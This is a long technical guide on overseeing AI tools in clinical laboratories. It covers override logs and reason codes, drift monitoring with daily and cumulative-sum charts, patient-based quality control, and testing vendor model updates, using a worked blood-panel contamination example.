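Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory, had a similar experience with her own algorithm, which finds the filters doctors insert in the body's largest vein to catch blood clots. A patient with a filter might already have an appointment about it, or be too ill for its removal to matter. She told Albert that she couldn't review 1,000 cases to find one filter that needed action. A laboratory that hears staff are ignoring a tool should first ask whether its warnings would change anything.

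### What surveys of staff can add

Surveys suggest that many staff will have little preparation for their first AI tool. The Turkish and Italian laboratory surveys both found gaps in training or understanding. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* reports similar gaps among French health professionals and students, most of whom were not laboratory staff. Of those who answered each question, 6.6% had received AI training, 9.2% felt very confident using AI and 78% wanted training. Other surveys cover people still in training, such as the Jordanian medical students and pathology trainees in *Awareness and Attitude Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students and Pathology Trainees* (Rjoop, Al-Qudah and colleagues, 2025).

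None of this predicts how a technologist will respond to a particular warning. Someone who distrusts AI in general may still accept a flag at the end of a long shift. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, participants who were less confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely more on the model, so a nervous beginner may be more likely to follow a wrong flag than to reject a correct one. The example laboratory would learn more by asking its own staff a short anonymous question, such as whether they had cleared any warning that week without checking it.

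### Reading an override log

An override log records each decision that departs from the tool's output. To interpret it, the laboratory has to find out later who was right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, use four categories:

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person followed it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
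| Person overrode it | Unwarranted scepticism | Appropriate scepticism |

Over 30 days, the example laboratory's tool would raise about 434 flags, 135 of them correct and 299 wrong. One group of staff handling all 434 might check each flag against the patient's earlier results and phone the ward when in doubt. A second group handling the same flags might clear about 63% of them out of habit, whether or not they are correct.

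| | Staff who check | Staff who clear by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags followed | 120 | 50 |
| Correct flags overridden | 15 | 85 |
| Wrong flags followed | 40 | 111 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 259 | 188 |
| Override rate | 63% | 63% |

The override rates are identical, but the second group releases 85 contaminated panels that the tool had caught, 70 more than the first.

A manager might hope for a low override rate, but here it would be bad news. Staff who always judged correctly would override every wrong flag and no others:

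ideal override rate = 1 − positive predictive value

Of this tool's flags, 69% were wrong. If staff had overridden only 20% of the flags, or 87, they would have followed at least 212 wrong ones, many of which would have led to a phone call or a needless blood draw.

When a tool is very accurate, careful and careless staff can both have low override rates. If a tool is wrong 2.3% of the time, as in Guo and colleagues' trial, perfect reviewers would override 2.3% of its answers, while reviewers who accepted everything would override none and pass on all its mistakes. A sudden change in the override rate can still be a useful warning sign, but the rate alone doesn't show that the tool is accurate or that staff are paying attention.

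The log should also cover panels that the tool did not flag. The example tool will miss about 15 contaminated panels a month, and a technologist who notices one is overriding the tool's "sound" result. Without these entries, the laboratory cannot tell whether staff have stopped looking for contamination themselves.

### Deciding who was right

Reviewers should judge each case blind, as in the silent run, and also without knowing the technologist's decision. The easiest mistake is to treat that decision as the correct answer. If the laboratory counts a flag as false because the technologist cleared it, every override becomes correct by definition.

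The choice of reference can change how much a tool appears to help. In an experiment by Baltay and colleagues, 51 secondary-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with and without a deliberately imperfect model. Measured against the labels in a public database, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without the model to 65.3% with it. A panel of radiology doctors then regraded the images and considered 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been chance. The panel members often disagreed with one another, so their grades were also an imperfect reference.

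Students reading X-rays are very different from technologists reading blood results, but the same problem will arise in a laboratory. If about 40% of flagged patients have suitable earlier and later panels, reviewers can determine whether about 110 of the first group's 274 overrides were correct. If they find that 6 of those 110 panels were contaminated, that suggests about 15 wrong overrides among the month's 274, though the true number could plausibly be from about 6 to 31. The other 164 overrides should stay in the log as "unresolved", not as correct.

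A log of final decisions also doesn't show whether a technologist followed the tool or had already reached the same answer. Baltay's students recorded their own answer before they saw the model's. Doing this for every blood panel would be too slow, but it is practical for a small sample. Once a quarter, each technologist could judge 20 old panels, first without the flags and then with them, including a few known to be wrong. The supervisor would then see who changes a correct answer to match the tool, without putting a patient at risk.

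### Reason codes that lead to an action

At the moment of an override, a technologist often can't know whether the tool was wrong. The code should therefore record why the person overrode it, and the reviewer should add the outcome later. Codes such as "disagree" or "clinical judgement" are quick to choose but give nobody anything to fix. The following set for the contamination flag is a suggestion and has not come from a trial:

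| Reason code | What it may reveal | Who follows it up |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the patient's recent results | The tool has missed or misread the previous panel | Technical supervisor |
| Known clinical cause, such as ketoacidosis | A group of patients in whom the tool raises many false holds | Technical supervisor and a clinical biochemist |
| Ward reports a clean draw | A false hold, or a collection problem that the ward hasn't noticed | Technical supervisor and the ward's lead nurse |
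| Already dealt with | A correct warning that arrived too late to help | Person responsible for the tool |
| Wrong or missing data on the screen | A fault in the connection | IT, the same day |
| No time to check | Too many flags or too few staff | Shift lead |
| Contamination found without a flag | A miss | Person responsible for the tool |
| Other, with a few words | A reason that the list lacks | Person responsible for the tool |

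The override reason "no time to check" will be useful only if staff can choose it without getting into trouble. If managers treat it as an admission of poor work, technologists will pick "known clinical cause" instead, and the laboratory will adjust the tool when the problem is staffing. For the same reason, reviewers should report overrides by shift or by reason and use individual figures only for training.

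### From a report to a change

Override codes suit routine disagreements, but technologists also need a way to report that something is broken, such as when every panel from one analyser is suddenly flagged. The simplest arrangement is a button beside the warning that attaches the specimen number, score, time and software version to a report, so the technologist only has to type what looked wrong.

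The plan already gives one person responsibility for the tool, and that person should answer every report. If a fault could cause wrong results to go out, the technologist should directly tell the senior person on duty, who can stop the tool without waiting for a reply to the report. Other reports can go to a short weekly meeting with the technical supervisor and someone from the bench. Those at the meeting should decide whether to correct the installation, change the procedure, ask the seller for a repair or leave things as they are. The person who reported the problem should hear the decision and the reason, especially if nothing will change.

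Suppose technologists at the example laboratory complain that the tool often flags patients who have received several litres of saline. The log records 45 overrides of these flags in a month, and reviewers confirm that most of the panels were sound. Switching off the flag for these patients would prevent the unnecessary alerts, but because they are on drips, their specimens are among the most likely to contain drip fluid.

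A better first step is to show the patient's last four chloride results beside the warning. A gradual rise suggests treatment, and a sudden jump suggests contamination. Adding these results changes the screen and the procedure but not the model, so the laboratory can undo the change in a day. The person responsible for the tool would test the new screen on old cases, and the director would sign the revised procedure. The next month's log would show whether staff had become better at telling treatment from contamination.

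When a laboratory buys its tool, many requests have to go to the seller. UTMB's pathologists asked Ibex, which makes their prostate tool, to support another type of prostate specimen, and Albert reports that the company is working on it. Ibex's breast tool still opens in a separate window from the patient's record, which the pathologists hope to change. A company has a commercial reason to listen to feature requests like these, but for error reports, the contract should name a contact and set a deadline for a reply.

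Very little evidence shows which of these arrangements works best. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study, found that participants wanted clinicians to be able to challenge and override AI outputs, and wanted organisations to support them with training and clear processes. One participant distinguished using a device from supervising a system. Such interviews can identify a need, but they can't show whether a weekly meeting catches more faults than a monthly one, or whether replying to a report encourages staff to report again. Mayo Clinic's staff asked for changes to their lists of disputed kidney stone results and got them, but the laboratory did not compare different ways of collecting those requests.

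When the example laboratory extends holding to evenings and nights, it could compare two ways of responding to staff reports. One shift could receive a personal reply to every report within two days, and the other a monthly summary. After three months, the laboratory could count the reports from each shift and how many revealed a real fault. The result would be only weak evidence, because there are just two shifts and they also differ in workload and staff.

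## Monitoring the tool after go-live

The laboratory keeps changing after go-live, even when the version of the tool is locked. Staff open a new lot of chloride reagent, the hospital adds a kidney ward, or the IT department replaces the software that feeds results to the tool. Any of these can cause drift, which is a change in the incoming data or in how the data relate to the correct answer, and drift can alter the tool's performance. Waggoner (2026), in *Clinical AI*, quotes Nicholas Spies of ARUP Laboratories as saying that laboratories' efforts to introduce AI often stop at the go-live date.

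### Which signals arrive first

*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* advises laboratories to monitor changes in the incoming data, missing values, the alert rate, overrides and clinical outcomes, as well as overall accuracy. The fastest of these signals show only that something has changed, and it takes longer to find out whether the tool is still right. The times below are estimates for the example laboratory.

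| Signal | How soon a problem can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Within an hour or two | Values that are present but wrong |
| Input data, such as average chloride | A day or two | Whether the change affects the tool's accuracy |
| Stored control cases | The next time staff run them | Changes in reagents or patients |
| Spiked specimens | A week or two | Faults that occur only with real contamination |
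| Flag rate | Days, if flags rise sharply | A fall in sensitivity |
| Overrides | A few weeks | Mistakes that staff share with the tool |
| Blinded re-review | A month or more | Rare misses |
| Patient outcomes | Months or years | Harm that nobody traces to a result |

Missing values are quick to interpret because a working connection rarely loses many values. Suppose the tool normally finds a previous panel for 60% of patients, or about 25 of the roughly 42 panels the laboratory handles each hour. If a change in record numbers cuts that to two, the fault is obvious within the hour.

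Average values reveal a change almost as quickly. If chloride results have a standard deviation of 5 mmol/L, the average of 1,000 has a standard error of only 0.16, so chance alone would hardly ever move it by 1 mmol/L, but a different mix of patients could. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a large shift in the input data may be harmless or harmful, so it does not by itself predict a loss of performance. If the example laboratory added 2 mmol/L to every chloride result during local validation, it already knows roughly how many extra flags such a shift would cause.

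To measure the tool's accuracy, staff need to compare its results with the true status of each specimen. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* calls this the ideal way to monitor a model but impractical for many diagnostic tools, because staff might have to follow patients for years or order tests they would not otherwise need. Reviewers can often use the patient's next panel to judge whether a specimen was contaminated, so a monthly blinded review is realistic for contamination.

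This review becomes more important if the tool starts releasing results on its own. For software that reports X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the software called normal. The paper also warns against relying on incident reports, since people report few of the problems with medical devices.

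### Sudden faults and slow drift

Staff will probably notice at once if a new laboratory information system disrupts the tool, but slow drift is harder to see. Matthew Hanna of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that small changes in patients, staining or reagents may affect only one component of a model, and that performance may decline gradually.

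The choice of baseline matters most for slow drift. Suppose each new lot of chloride reagent gives results 0.5 mmol/L higher than the last, and the laboratory accepts differences of up to 1 mmol/L between lots. Every change of lot passes, but after four changes results are 2 mmol/L higher than at the start. A control chart with limits recalculated every month from the latest data has the same weakness, because each month's drift is included in the next month's limits. The example laboratory should keep the silent run as a fixed baseline and replace it only after someone has explained the change.

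A sudden fault needs an automatic alert that reaches bench staff the same day. For slow drift, a monthly comparison with the original baseline is more useful. Breaking the comparison down by analyser, reagent lot and patient group helps because a fault on one of four analysers may hardly change the overall figures.

### Pittsburgh's schedule and the dispute over intervals

Pittsburgh wrote its own monitoring procedures because no formal guidelines existed. Its staff run daily controls for a tool that measures antibody stains (immunostains). Every month they check this tool and others for drift from their original output. The others include one that finds acid-fast bacilli (bacteria such as the one that causes tuberculosis) and one that assists with prostate cancer diagnosis. For these, Pittsburgh has a standard data set with known answers, and Hanna says the goal is to check performance at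 least every six months.

Hanna thinks there are arguments for and against a daily control. He told Albert that everyone agrees laboratories must monitor performance over time, but that they have not settled how or how often.

The faults a control can detect depend on whether it is a stored image or a freshly stained slide. A stored image is easy to run and can expose a failed update or a broken connection before the day's work starts. But a locked model normally gives the same answer to the same image every day, so a stored image cannot reveal a weakening stain. A freshly stained control slide tests the stain, the scanner and the software together.

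Some slides already carry suitable control tissue. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a Geneva tool that checks about 100 slides a week for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. The tool detects the control tissue on a slide and excludes it from the analysis. A laboratory could score that tissue separately, as a control stained and scanned together with the patient's specimen.

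The interval should depend on how many extra errors the laboratory can tolerate. If a check reliably finds a fault that may start on any day, then on average:

extra errors before detection ≈ extra errors per day × days between checks ÷ 2

If the example tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, it misses 1.5 more contaminated panels a day. It would miss about 137 extra panels before anyone noticed if it were checked every six months, compared with about five if it were checked weekly. Six months may be reasonable for a stable tool that pathologists double-check on every slide, but it is too long for this tool, which has no other check.

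Formal guidance may still be some way off. In 2024, Hanna and his co-authors made 15 recommendations, including continued monitoring, in a concept paper for the College of American Pathologists, but they found too little evidence for a formal guideline. By late 2025, Hanna thought the field nearly had enough evidence, though he warned that the published tools might differ too much to compare easily. Waggoner's preview of a 2026 conference session still lists the lack of established evidence and best practice as one of the biggest gaps.

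### A control chart for the example laboratory

The simplest chart plots the number of flags each day. If flags occur independently and at a steady rate, their standard deviation is the square root of their average. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side:

limits = 14.45 ± 3 × √14.45 = 14.45 ± 11.4

The laboratory would therefore investigate any day with three or fewer flags, or with 26 or more. A tool that is working properly would reach one of these limits by chance about once every eight months.

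Real counts often vary more than the formula predicts, so the laboratory should compare the formula with the spread it saw in the silent run. It also needs separate limits for quiet days. On a Sunday with 400 panels, it expects about 5.8 flags, so the upper limit is 13 and there is no lower limit.

Suppose specificity falls from 99% to 98%. Wrong flags double to about 20 a day, raising the total to about 24. That average is still within the limits, but about 40% of days would now have 26 flags or more, so the laboratory would have a 97% chance of at least one alarm within a week.

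A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% is more dangerous and much harder to see. Correct flags drop from 4.5 to 3 a day, which lowers the total only from 14.5 to 13. The daily chart would raise an alarm about once every 16 months, half as often as when the tool was working. A monthly total would probably not reveal the problem either, because it would fall from about 434 flags to 389, still above the lower limit of about 371.

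The flag count also can't distinguish a problem from an improvement. If nurses improved their technique and contamination fell by a third, the tool would raise almost exactly the same 13 flags a day.

The stop criterion in the stage table would not detect the fall in sensitivity either. It suspends the tool if fewer than 15% of checkable flags are correct over two weeks, and 23% would still be correct after that fall. After the fall in specificity, about 18% would be correct, so the criterion would usually miss that problem too, and the daily count would be needed to detect it.

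### Control cases for missed contamination

To detect a fall in sensitivity, the laboratory needs specimens it knows are contaminated, because a random audit of unflagged panels finds too few misses to be useful, as in the silent run. Each week, staff could take leftover plasma from 20 patients, add 10% drip fluid, and run the specimens through the live system under test names.

If the tool normally flags 90% of such specimens, staff expect 18 warnings a week. They could investigate whenever they get 14 or fewer. A count that low would occur by chance about once in 88 weeks even if sensitivity had not changed. If sensitivity had fallen to 60%, the chance of a count that low would be 87% in the first week and 98% within two weeks.

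The plasma has to come from new patients each week. If staff reuse the same 20 stored panels, a locked tool will keep giving the same 20 answers. Stored panels are still worth running every morning, because any change in their scores means someone has altered the software or the data format.

The laboratory must also make its controls with the fluids that the wards are using. If the hospital replaces saline with a balanced solution, whose salts are closer to those in blood, contamination becomes harder to recognise and the tool's sensitivity falls, but controls made with saline continue to pass. Someone on the wards or in the pharmacy should tell the laboratory before such a change.

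Spiked specimens only imitate real contamination, so the laboratory should also continue the comparison with blood counts that it began in the silent run. If staff confirm 40 contaminated panels a month this way, a tool working as expected would have flagged about 36 of them. At 60% sensitivity it would have flagged about 24, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

### Cumulative-sum charts

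A daily chart considers each count separately, so it can ignore a long run of slightly high days. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess. Laboratories already use it for control specimens, and *Standardization of case definition and development of early-warning model* uses it to detect outbreaks of respiratory infection. For a rise in flags:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's flags − average − allowance)

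The allowance is a small excess left out of the sum so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a decision limit. *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance*, which describes quality control in a long-running study in Tehran, uses an allowance of half a standard deviation and a decision limit of five standard deviations. For the example laboratory, these are about 1.9 and 19 flags, so the sum grows on any day with more than about 16.4 flags.

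Suppose the tool raises 20, 18, 23, 19 and 22 flags on five consecutive days. The sum rises from 3.6 on the first day to 5.2, 11.8, 14.4 and then 20.0. The fifth value triggers an alarm, even though no daily count reached 26. A second sum tracks low counts in the same way.

| Change in the tool | Flags per day | Average wait, daily limits | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity falls to 98% | 24.4 | 2–3 days | 3 days |
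| Specificity falls to 98.5% | 19.4 | 11 days | 7 days |
| Specificity falls to 98.7% | 17.4 | 31 days | 15 days |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 13.0 | 16 months | about 10 weeks |
| No change (false alarm) | 14.5 | 8 months | more than a year |

These figures are approximate and assume 1,000 panels every day. The CUSUM is clearly better for small changes in specificity, but the daily limits catch large ones slightly sooner, so the example laboratory should use both charts. Detecting the fall in sensitivity would still take ten weeks, during which the tool would miss about 100 more panels, and the laboratory could not tell from the chart whether the tool had got worse or the nurses had got better.

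Researchers have also applied CUSUM charts to clinical AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites examples from earlier work but finds only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation.

### Quality control based on patient results

Laboratories can also check the analyser using patients' results, an approach called patient-based real-time quality control. In the simplest version, software calculates a moving average of recent results for a test such as sodium and raises an alarm if the average leaves its usual range. This works between runs of control specimens and needs no extra material. It matters for AI because the tool depends on the same measurements. A sudden rise in contamination flags may mean that the chloride method has shifted while the tool is working as before.

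Control specimens can miss a change that appears in patients' results, as happened at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the case, which involved a test for thyroid peroxidase antibodies, a sign of autoimmune thyroid disease. Before June 2024, about 30% of hospital patients tested positive. This rose to 46% in June and 61% in July. Among mostly healthy people having routine check-ups, the rate rose from 11% to 30% and then to 53%.

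Staff had run control specimens twice a day, and all had passed. They had also compared the new reagent batch with the old one on ten patients' specimens, as they did for every new batch. The cause was a faulty batch that contained small clots and varied widely between vials. The laboratory replaced it, recalled reports and retested patients.

Ma and colleagues set alarm limits at three standard deviations from the earlier daily average, or about 21% to 38% for hospital patients. The daily rate began to rise often after 1 June. But they analysed the rates retrospectively, and the laboratory ran more than 28,000 of these tests in June and July. A chart would have saved time only if someone had checked it in the first week.

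*Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026), from Gazi University in Ankara, describes the method closest to a flag-rate chart. Across the latest 20 creatinine results, the method added one for each result too far above the patient's previous one and subtracted one for each too far below, so ordinary changes in opposite directions cancelled out. It raised an alarm only after the total exceeded its limit three times in a row.

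When the researchers added a 15% error to stored results, the method usually detected it within about 30 patients, or 18 minutes. It also raised false alarms in eight of 55 error-free batches from a single week. The researchers chose the alarm limits using the same data, so the method might do worse in a new week.

Their results also show that the failure rate depends on the mix of patients. With no error added, 21% of inpatients' results failed the delta check, compared with 15% of outpatients'. On a weekend with few outpatients, the failure rate would rise even if the analyser was working perfectly. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad list season, referral patterns and ordering habits among the other changes that can affect patient-based methods.

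A learned model can allow for some of these differences. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC*, trained a neural network to predict each patient's tumour marker result from age, sex, department, diagnosis and a baseline value. They charted the difference between the predicted and measured results. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this method cut the number of patient results affected before an error was detected by an average of 62% compared with the traditional chart.

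Only about half of the differences were statistically significant, and the errors were simulated. Both methods missed one of the smaller errors in CA19-9, a marker used mainly for pancreatic cancer. A second AI method was on average 23% slower than the traditional chart, so a learned model is not automatically a better monitor.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a laboratory with 1,000 results a day would have about one false alarm a day for each test it monitored. For one marker, the actual rate was 0.5% until the researchers widened the limits by a quarter. They acknowledge that a laboratory would discover such a problem only after many false alarms.

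Su and colleagues also ran both methods on live results. When slow processing of blood samples caused a batch of high results for another tumour marker, the neural network raised an alarm a day earlier than the traditional chart. This is encouraging, but it is a single incident.

The older cumulative-sum method also works on patient results. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes a system by Sampson and colleagues that estimates the chance of a measurement error from 14 chemistry results, the day and the time. The system then adds up the scores until midnight. It detected simulated errors within 7 to 80 samples, while a simpler version without the day and time needed 87 to 172. For albumin, the full version found 98% of the errors and the simpler one found 61%. The example laboratory could likewise adjust its expected flags for the day of the week and the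 share of inpatients.

### How often tools get worse

The often-quoted finding that 91% of AI models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common types of model on 32 data sets, giving 128 pairs. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it on later data, and repeated this thousands of times with different start dates. Performance declined over time in 91% of the pairs.

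The models predicted the weather in Basel, flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks and waiting times at four outpatient facilities, so none of the data came from laboratory tests. The pairs were also far from independent, because each data set appeared four times and the stocks belonged to the same market. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) states that the figure does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and the same applies to laboratory tools in general. A contamination tool may degrade more slowly than a model of stock prices because the composition of saline does not change, although patients and reagents do.

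The patterns Vela and colleagues found are more useful than the percentage. They excluded data sets with abrupt changes, yet some models worked well for a year and then failed quickly. On one of these data sets, another type of model stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error barely changed, but the worst errors grew. A laboratory should therefore not assume that steady input data mean steady performance, and should check the worst errors as well as the average.

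Drift can harm medical models. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals, in which a monitoring system detected harmful changes without access to the correct answers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a model updated after such alarms performed much better than a locked one. The model was not a laboratory tool, and the result does not justify updates without testing and approval.

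Published reports of a clinical laboratory catching drift in its own AI tool are hard to find. The two recent Beijing incidents involved a faulty reagent and slow sample processing, not a failing model. Radiology has more AI tools in use but not many more reports of monitoring them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice, and that few published reports describe practical experience of monitoring such tools. The lack of reports is poor evidence that laboratory tools are stable, because few laboratories use them and those that do may not be checking for drift or publishing what they find.

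## Handling model updates the laboratory cannot inspect

A locked tool can lose accuracy because the laboratory around it changes, but an update changes the tool itself, often on a date the seller chooses. Radiologists at University Hospitals in Cleveland saw such a change when they received a new version of an FDA-cleared tool that measures calcium in the coronary arteries, a sign of heart disease. Carey's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* reports that version 1.4 was trained on more data than version 1.3 and was better at outlining calcium and detecting stents.

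The scores then fell, with the average in patients without stents dropping 36%, from 452.7 to 288.5, and some patients moved to a different risk category. AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports that the radiologists preferred the old version in most cases and that going back to it was not automatic.

The researchers compared the new version with the old one, so the fall doesn't prove which was right. The radiologists may also have preferred scores they were used to. But a doctor who compared a patient's new score with last year's could have concluded that the patient had improved when they hadn't.

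### Why release notes and weights are not enough

Release notes usually describe average performance on the seller's own cases. A laboratory needs to know which of its own results will change, and even full access to the model would not reveal this.

Suppose a contamination tool uses a rule that anyone can read. It flags a panel when chloride has risen by at least 8 mmol/L since the previous panel and calcium has fallen. An update lowers the chloride threshold to 7 mmol/L. The director understands the change completely, but the number of extra flags depends on how many patients have a chloride rise between 7 and 8 mmol/L along with a fall in calcium. That might be two a day in a laboratory serving outpatient clinics and 20 a day in one serving an intensive care unit.

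A real model may have thousands or millions of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and few of them mean anything alone. Even if the laboratory knew them all, it would not know how many of its patients fall between the old boundary and the new one. The practical way to find out is to run both versions on its own specimens.

### Changes that leave the model alone

The output can also change when the model stays the same. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, feature definitions, data interfaces, thresholds and software dependencies among the possible causes. A feature is a value that the software calculates for the model, such as the change in chloride since the last panel. These are examples for the contamination tool:

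| What changes | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The software fills in a missing potassium with an average value instead of refusing to score the panel | Panels that staff should treat as unchecked look sound |
| Feature definition | The anion gap now includes potassium, as it does in some laboratories | Every gap rises by about 4 mmol/L, so the low gap that saline causes looks normal |
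| Threshold | The seller lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75 | Staff get more flags, with the same scores as before |
| Interface | The laboratory information system starts rounding calcium to whole numbers | The model cannot see small falls |
| Software library | A new release rounds numbers differently | Panels close to the threshold gain or lose a flag |
| Hosted language model | The provider replaces the model or changes its settings | The wording or content of comments changes |

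The kidney model in *The silent trial* is an extreme case of a model receiving unfamiliar input. In its first silent run, it classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed (100% sensitivity, 0% specificity), partly because the images were in a different format from its training data.

The laboratory therefore has to lock the threshold, preprocessing and supporting software as well as the model file. Each version number should refer to one combination of all four, and a change to any of them needs a new number and a test.

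The test can be short if the change is not supposed to affect the output. After a security patch, for example, staff could rerun 1,000 stored panels the same day. The scores should match the earlier ones except for tiny rounding differences, and no flag should change. If a flag does change, the patch has altered the tool, and the laboratory should treat it as a full update.

### What a predetermined change control plan covers

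In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans, which spare manufacturers a new submission for each listed change. The FDA's guidance, which Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad summarise, asks for these parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, which should keep the device within its intended use.
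- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer sets out how it will develop, test and release each change, including the data it will use and the results the new version must reach.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan for a contamination tool might allow yearly retraining on panels from more hospitals if sensitivity stays above 88% and specificity above 98.8% on a fixed test set. It would not normally allow the company to extend the tool to blood counts, which would be a new use.

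The guidance recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has a plan, and that the manufacturer update the labelling as it makes changes. The FDA's public summary of the clearance normally outlines the plan too. The detailed protocol often stays confidential, so the laboratory may learn that a new version passed its test but not which patients the test included. The laboratory should ask whether the plan allows automatic updates, and whether the company gives every customer the same version or adapts the tool to each site.

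Proscia's Concentriq AP-Dx, a platform pathologists use to view digital slides and make diagnoses, has a much narrower change control plan. The FDA cleared the platform in February 2024 for use with one Hamamatsu scanner. A new clearance, announced in August 2026, added a Leica scanner, cloud deployment and the change control plan. According to Proscia (2026), the plan lets the company add support for other FDA-cleared scanners, image formats and displays without another submission. As the company describes it, the plan would not let Proscia add software that makes a diagnosis.

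A change under this plan could still affect an AI tool, because scanners differ in colour and sharpness and a laboratory may run another company's cancer detector on images from the same platform. Proscia's plan does not extend that detector's clearance to the new scanner. Before using the two together, the laboratory should read the detector's instructions, then scan a set of slides on both the old and new scanners and compare the detector's ratings. If no rating changes on 300 slides, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, by the rule of three.

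Nicholas Spies told Albert that FDA approval removes some but not all of the validation burden, and the same applies to an update under a plan. A laboratory with more newborns or dialysis patients than the manufacturer's test set could get a different result.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two versions can have identical accuracy and still disagree on many specimens. Suppose the old and new versions of the contamination tool both have a specificity of 99%. On 10,000 clean panels, each raises 100 wrong flags. The number of panels on which they disagree is:

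disagreements = old wrong flags + new wrong flags − 2 × wrong flags they share

If the old and new versions of the model each flag 100 panels, they disagree on none when they flag the same panels, on 80 when they have 60 flagged panels in common, and on 200 when they have none in common.

The laboratory's control charts would not show this because the daily number of flags stays the same, but bench staff might notice. If the old version's wrong flags were spread across the hospital and half of the new version's come from the dialysis unit, dialysis patients now have far more delayed results and repeat blood draws.

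The same problem is riskier with contaminated panels. If both versions catch 90% of 200 contaminated panels, each misses 20. In the worst case, the old version would have caught all 20 that the new one misses.

### The update procedure

The example laboratory could handle each update in five steps:

1. **Lock the current version.** Turn off automatic updates, record the version number and settings, and check that the current version can be reinstalled.
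2. **Run both versions on the same stored cases.** Use the last two weeks of panels, 14,000 in all, and the known contaminated panels from local validation. Store each case in the form in which it arrived from the laboratory information system, because a cleaned-up table would bypass the preprocessing and the interface.
3. **Review every disagreement.** Reviewers judge each panel without knowing which version flagged it.
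4. **Run the new version silently.** For two weeks, the old version continues to advise staff while the new one scores the same live panels out of sight.
5. **Switch, with the old version ready.** The director approves the change, and staff switch on a weekday morning when IT is available. The old version keeps running unseen for another month.

Step 3 takes the most staff time. The results for the 14,000 panels might look like this:

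| | Both flag | Only old flags | Only new flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated (70) | 59 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Sound (13,930) | 79 | 60 | 46 | 13,745 |

The two versions disagree on 116 panels, which take about 12 hours to review at six minutes each. The new version looks better overall because it catches two more contaminated panels and raises 14 fewer wrong flags.

But the new version also misses four panels that the old version caught. If three of those contained dextrose, the new version may be worse at finding dangerous, falsely high glucose results, which the totals alone would not show. The laboratory could ask the seller to fix this, or accept the update and add a rule that holds very high glucose results for review.

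Reviewers would miss the one contaminated panel that neither version flagged, because the versions agree on it. They also could not resolve many of the 116 if only about 40% of these patients have suitable earlier and later panels. The known contaminated panels help with both problems because their status is already settled.

Testing both versions on the same cases also makes real differences easier to detect. Suppose that, of 200 known contaminated panels, the old version catches 180 and the new one catches 170, missing 15 that the old version caught and catching five that it missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 25. If staff had instead tested each version on a different set of 200 panels, a gap at least as large as the one between 180 and 170 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

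### How this differs from checking a new reagent lot

Laboratories already do something similar when a new lot of reagent arrives. Staff measure the same patient specimens with both lots, compare the differences with a limit set beforehand, and keep using the old lot until the new one passes. A director can use this routine to explain software updates to staff.

Checking a software update takes far more specimens than checking a new reagent lot. A new lot usually shifts most results in the same direction, so 20 specimens can reveal a problem. A software update may reverse only 2% of flags, in which case a sample of 20 panels would include at least one reversed flag only about a third of the time.

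Unlike a reagent, the old version of the software doesn't run out or expire, so a laboratory can keep it for years if the seller allows it.

### Small losses that add up

Reagent lots can drift upwards in small steps that each pass, and software updates can do the same. Suppose the laboratory accepts any update that loses no more than three percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version, and each of the next five updates loses two:

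| Version | Sensitivity | Change from previous version | Change from original | Contaminated panels missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – | 183 |
| Update 1 | 88% | −2 | −2 | 219 |
| Update 2 | 86% | −2 | −4 | 256 |
| Update 3 | 84% | −2 | −6 | 292 |
| Update 4 | 82% | −2 | −8 | 329 |
| Update 5 | 80% | −2 | −10 | 365 |

Every update passes, but the final version misses twice as many contaminated panels as the original. If the laboratory had compared each version with the original, using the same three-point limit, it would have rejected the second update.

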